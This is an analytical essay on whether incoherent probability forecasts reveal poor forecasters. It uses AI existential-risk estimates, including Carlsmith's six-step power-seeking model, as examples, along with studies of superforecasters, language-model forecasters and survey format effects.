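Ruth could correct her forecasts more sensibly if she knew how the mistake arose. If she typed her answers into the wrong boxes, she should swap them. If she thought hard about extinction but rushed the catastrophe question, she should raise her catastrophe forecast above 3%. If she pictured extinction so vividly that she overestimated its probability, she should lower that forecast below 1%. Her current answers violate the rules of probability, but those rules don't determine which of these corrections is right.

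Joe Carlsmith, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had to make a choice like this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had happened:

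| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems that can plan and understand power become feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
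| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps instead of six, and versions that asked for the chance of things going well. All gave about the same answer, but he soon decided that 5% was too low. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he explains that a 5% overall risk and a 65% chance of advanced AI implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to over 10%. If he still gave advanced AI a 65% chance, that implied a risk above 15% once it arrived.

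Carlsmith's published numbers were coherent, so a repair algorithm would have left them unchanged. They conflicted only with how worried he expected to be in the future, which he hadn't written down as a probability. He could have resolved the conflict by deciding that this future worry was exaggerated. He points out that someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. He sided with his future self, who would have seen more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call.

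The revision is also hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate. A coherent forecaster can't believe there is more than a 50% chance that one of their probabilities will later double. If Carlsmith had seen a 60% chance of ending up at 10% or more, his estimate should already have been at least 6%. He isn't sure that he received enough new evidence to justify doubling his estimate, and he may simply have been wrong in 2021. He thinks people should admit such mistakes instead of keeping an old number for the sake of consistency.

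He is also wary of reading much into contradictions between tiny probabilities. In his example, someone pressed for the chance that the next president is a potato says one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later says one in 10⁴⁰. On a ratio measure, this is a ten-billion-fold error, even though neither number means much.

Hickman (2024), in *How Not To Predict The Future*, describes a much larger conflict in her forecasts. Using Carlsmith's six steps with her own probabilities, she got a 16.1% chance of existential catastrophe. She then got 1.7% with a colleague's method, which multiplies the chances that AI will have the motive (30.4%), the means (10%) and the opportunity (60%) to cause doom, and that all three will coincide (95%).

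Using squared distance to resolve the conflict would give the average, 8.9%, and using logarithmic distance would give about 5%. Neither result would tell her the source of the conflict. Most of it comes from her 10% for means. If she had said 90%, the second method would have given 15.6%. With Carlsmith's steps, she had put the chance that very powerful AI becomes feasible at 80%. If such AI would usually be capable of causing doom, her 10% was too low. Otherwise, her probabilities for the later steps, where AI overpowers humanity, were probably too high.

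Hickman recommends trying several methods, averaging the results with more weight on the convincing ones, and then using judgement. One of her own mistakes shows why a detailed calculation shouldn't always be preferred. In September 2022 she listed ways that Xi Jinping could stop being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, such as death, removal or retirement. Each seemed unlikely, but together they came to 28%, so she gave him a 72% chance of staying. The average forecast on the site she was using was 94%, and he stayed. Hickman says she went wrong because it was easy to invent new ways for Xi to go and hard to judge how unlikely each one was. Carlsmith had corrected his forecast by raising a total that looked too low, but Hickman would have had to lower her estimates for the individual events, because their total was too high.

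## Whether incoherence reveals a poor forecaster

A contradiction is a reason to distrust a person's other forecasts only if people who avoid such mistakes also predict events better. Psychologists have tested this with questions that can be scored fairly soon, and computer scientists have tested it with language models.

### Tests on people

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that most early studies found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. They suggest that the people in those studies may have been too similar in skill for a link to show up, so they compared three very different groups: superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of large geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community; "regular" forecasters, who had done less well in the same tournaments; and undergraduates with no forecasting experience.

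Superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates took two online surveys, six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Most of the coherence tasks tested whether people could reason correctly from evidence. In one, they had to work out how likely a woman with a positive scan is to have breast cancer, given that 1% of women have it and that the scan detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it would test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or roughly 8%.

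These are the shares of each group that answered correctly:

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Turn down a test that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
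| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on every task, but most of them still got the breast cancer problem wrong, and their wrong answers were generally about as far off as everyone else's. Some of their advantage may have come from teaching, since they had worked in teams and some had studied probability, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and had no training in it.

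Mellers and colleagues also combined all their measures into one score, which correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But that score included two other skills, one of which was giving clearly different numbers to "almost certain" and "almost impossible", so we can't attribute the correlations to coherence alone.

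*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) used a test closer to the checks on the XPT. Its questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, asks people to apply rules of probability, such as that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale made better forecasts. The scale also predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait or demographic variable measured. Ho (2020) describes its correlation with accuracy as high compared with earlier estimates, though it could still be modest if those estimates were mostly low.

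This is good evidence that people who understand probability tend to forecast better. It is weaker evidence about someone who breaks a rule once in the XPT, because they may know the rule but have typed a number in the wrong box. A questionnaire designed to measure coherence can also average out a careless answer, while a check of someone's AI extinction and AI catastrophe forecasts for one year compares only two numbers.

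Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, list coherence among several predictors of a forecaster's accuracy but say that past accuracy consistently predicts it better than the rest. Coherence is attractive for judging forecasts about 2100 mainly because nobody has a track record on events that far ahead.

### Giving coherent people more weight

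Even a weak link between coherence and accuracy can be useful when combining many people's forecasts. Coherence weighting gives more weight in the group average to people whose answers fit together better. Suppose Ann gives rain a 70% chance and no rain 30%, while Ben gives rain 40% and no rain 80%, which add up to 120%. The simple average for rain is 55%. If Ann's answers count three times as much as Ben's because hers add up to 100%, the average becomes 62.5%.

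Mellers and colleagues cite four studies in which such methods made group forecasts more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. One is by Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. The 30% doesn't measure how much worse the incoherent forecasters were, because Karvetski and colleagues also repaired people's answers to make them coherent, which improves accuracy even if everyone is then weighted equally. In the example, repair would change Ben's forecasts to 30% and 70%, and the weighted average for rain would fall to 60%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) treats repair and weighting as separate steps that both help.

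Expecting a similar gain from the XPT would also be risky. To weight people by coherence, researchers need enough related questions to tell careless people from unlucky ones. They also need known outcomes to learn how much extra weight coherent people deserve, and the questions about extinction don't provide any.

### Tests on language models

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, so the link between incoherence and accuracy is easier to study in them than in people. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested up to 14 forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The researchers took 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all with known answers. They then generated related questions, such as whether each event would not happen, and measured incoherence as the profit a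 trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The table shows the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score. A positive number means that the less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Nested events | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A total and its parts | 0.14 | −0.24 |
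| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A plain probability is a weighted average of conditional ones | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules tested | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, coherent models forecast better. But following the rules that apply most directly to the XPT, about nested events and totals, is among the weaker predictors of forecasting skill. With so few forecasters, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. The results also depend on the measure of incoherence. With a second measure, the correlation for the weighted-average rule on the first set of questions was 0.77 instead of 0.20.

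Coherence and accuracy are linked partly because stronger models are better at tasks in general. The models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Coherence predicted the Brier scores only slightly better, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. The studies of people have the same problem, since intelligence is correlated with both coherence and accuracy.

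Even a capable model could be very incoherent. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. A failure was about as bad as giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o mini more coherent. Their system asked the model several related questions, adjusted the answers to be consistent with each other, and kept the adjusted answer to the original question. This reduced violations of the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy.

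That is consistent with the theorem that repair always improves the total Brier score, because the theorem covers the total for all the repaired answers and the system kept only one. Suppose a forecaster gives rain 50% and no rain 60%, and a repair changes these to 45% and 55%. If it rains, the total penalty falls from 0.610 to 0.605, but the forecast for rain has become worse.

Newer models show a similar link between consistency and accuracy. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, measured how far it had to move nine agents' answers to make them consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, needed an average change of 0.96 points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine, the correlation between the consistency and accuracy rankings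 was 0.85. As in the earlier study, this compares whole systems over many questions, so it provides little evidence about what a single contradiction means.

### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT used reciprocal scoring to measure the quality of forecasts on the long-run questions. In the version that Karger and colleagues proposed before the tournament, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the teams can't communicate, the best way to predict what other thoughtful people will say is to work out the right answer. The organisers can score the predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. Karger and colleagues say these scores closely track ordinary accuracy on short-run questions.

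The method works less well if forecasters know something about each other's opinions. Someone who thinks the other team is too relaxed about AI should predict a low forecast from them, whatever the truth is. In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. The score measured the accuracy of the predictions about others, so a person could score very well while giving incoherent forecasts of their own.

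People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares the medians of the top fifth with those of everyone in the same group:

| Group | People answering on extinction | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29 | 12% | 3% |
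| Top fifth of AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

If these scores identify the best forecasters, the risk of AI extinction is much lower than either group's overall median. But the top fifth of AI experts is only five people, so its median is one person's answer. A simpler explanation for the superforecasters' high scores is that they may just know what their friends think. They did better than the experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

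People also tend to assume that others agree with them. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with an unusually high estimate will score badly if they make this mistake, even if their estimate is right. But this can't fully explain the results. The top scorers' medians for AI extinction are below the medians of both full groups, and people who assumed everyone shared such low estimates would have guessed too low when predicting others' forecasts.

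### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

The questions that had resolved by mid-2025 test skill more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which is one reason not to judge the group medians by individual answers.

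Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

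The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but short-run accuracy had a near-zero correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. This counts against placing more trust in the experts' higher estimates of AI risk. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a likely reason for the near-zero correlation before the results were in. The participants who were most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was more accurate.

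A direct test of coherence as a sign of forecasting skill would compare the number of contradictions in each participant's long-run answers with their accuracy on these 38 questions. The institute's summary of the results doesn't include this comparison, which might be inconclusive anyway if very few participants contradicted themselves.

### How careful people can contradict themselves

Some contradictions have little to do with judgement. The participants faced dozens of questions, and tired people mistype numbers or forget their earlier answers. They may also read two related questions differently, as probably happened with the questions about economic growth.

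Rounding is less likely to explain a contradiction between nested forecasts than it seems. If someone rounds both to the same number of decimal places, they may become equal, which is allowed, but the larger can't end up below the smaller. Rounding causes a contradiction only if it is uneven, for example if someone rounds 0.14% for catastrophe to 0.1% but leaves extinction at 0.13%. Rounding can more easily make a total disagree with its parts. If forecasts are rounded to the nearest percent, three separate risks of 0.4% each become zero, while their total of 1.2% becomes 1%.

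Small random errors cause a more serious problem, because they make people with some views contradict themselves more often than others. Suppose one person believes that AI catastrophe has a 3.1% chance and AI extinction a 3% chance, because they think almost any AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. Another believes the chances are 2% and 0.02%. If each answer can randomly be up to 10% too high or too low, the first person will give extinction a higher chance than catastrophe about a third of the time, and the second never will. The first person is no more careless, but the two chances they believe in are so close that a small error can reverse their order.

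The same is true of deadlines. Someone who expects almost no risk from AI after 2050 should give nearly equal answers for 2050 and 2100, so a small slip can put the answers in the wrong order. Coherence weighting based on these checks could therefore favour people who think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, or that most of the risk comes late in the century. To avoid this, researchers could count only large violations, such as an extinction forecast ten times the catastrophe forecast.

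People can also contradict themselves because they have learned something. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. If a survey had recorded her first answer for stings and a later one for "stings from bees", the two might well have been inconsistent, even though her forecasting had improved.

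A questionnaire could flag conflicting answers and ask people to fix them. This would catch typing errors and make the forecasts more useful. But coherence would then be almost worthless for comparing forecasters, since nearly everyone would be coherent.

### How coherent answers can be badly wrong

A forecaster can pass the checks without knowing anything about AI. Answering 0% to every question passes all of them, and answering 50% to every question passes the checks on nested events, deadlines and totals. Coherence weighting could therefore give full weight to the people who put AI extinction at exactly zero (counted in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*), although that is probably their worst forecast.

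A survey of the public shows how large an error can be in forecasts that pass the checks. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100, and their median answers were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. It then asked them again in a different format, which gave examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had them fill in the blank in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause, so the estimate for AI was about 600,000 times lower.

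Within each survey, the two medians are coherent, because AI extinction is rated less likely than extinction from any cause. They contradict each other only across the surveys, since the same group put extinction by AI at 2% in one and extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million in the other. If the institute had used only one format, no coherence check could have revealed that the answers depended so heavily on the format.

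The experiment doesn't show that the lower numbers are better, or that odds alone caused the drop, since the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. When it later removed the rarest examples, Karger says, several people chose the lowest probability left on the list. They may have meant only that extinction by AI was very unlikely. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to thinking about small probabilities, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold gap between their medians for AI extinction by 2100.
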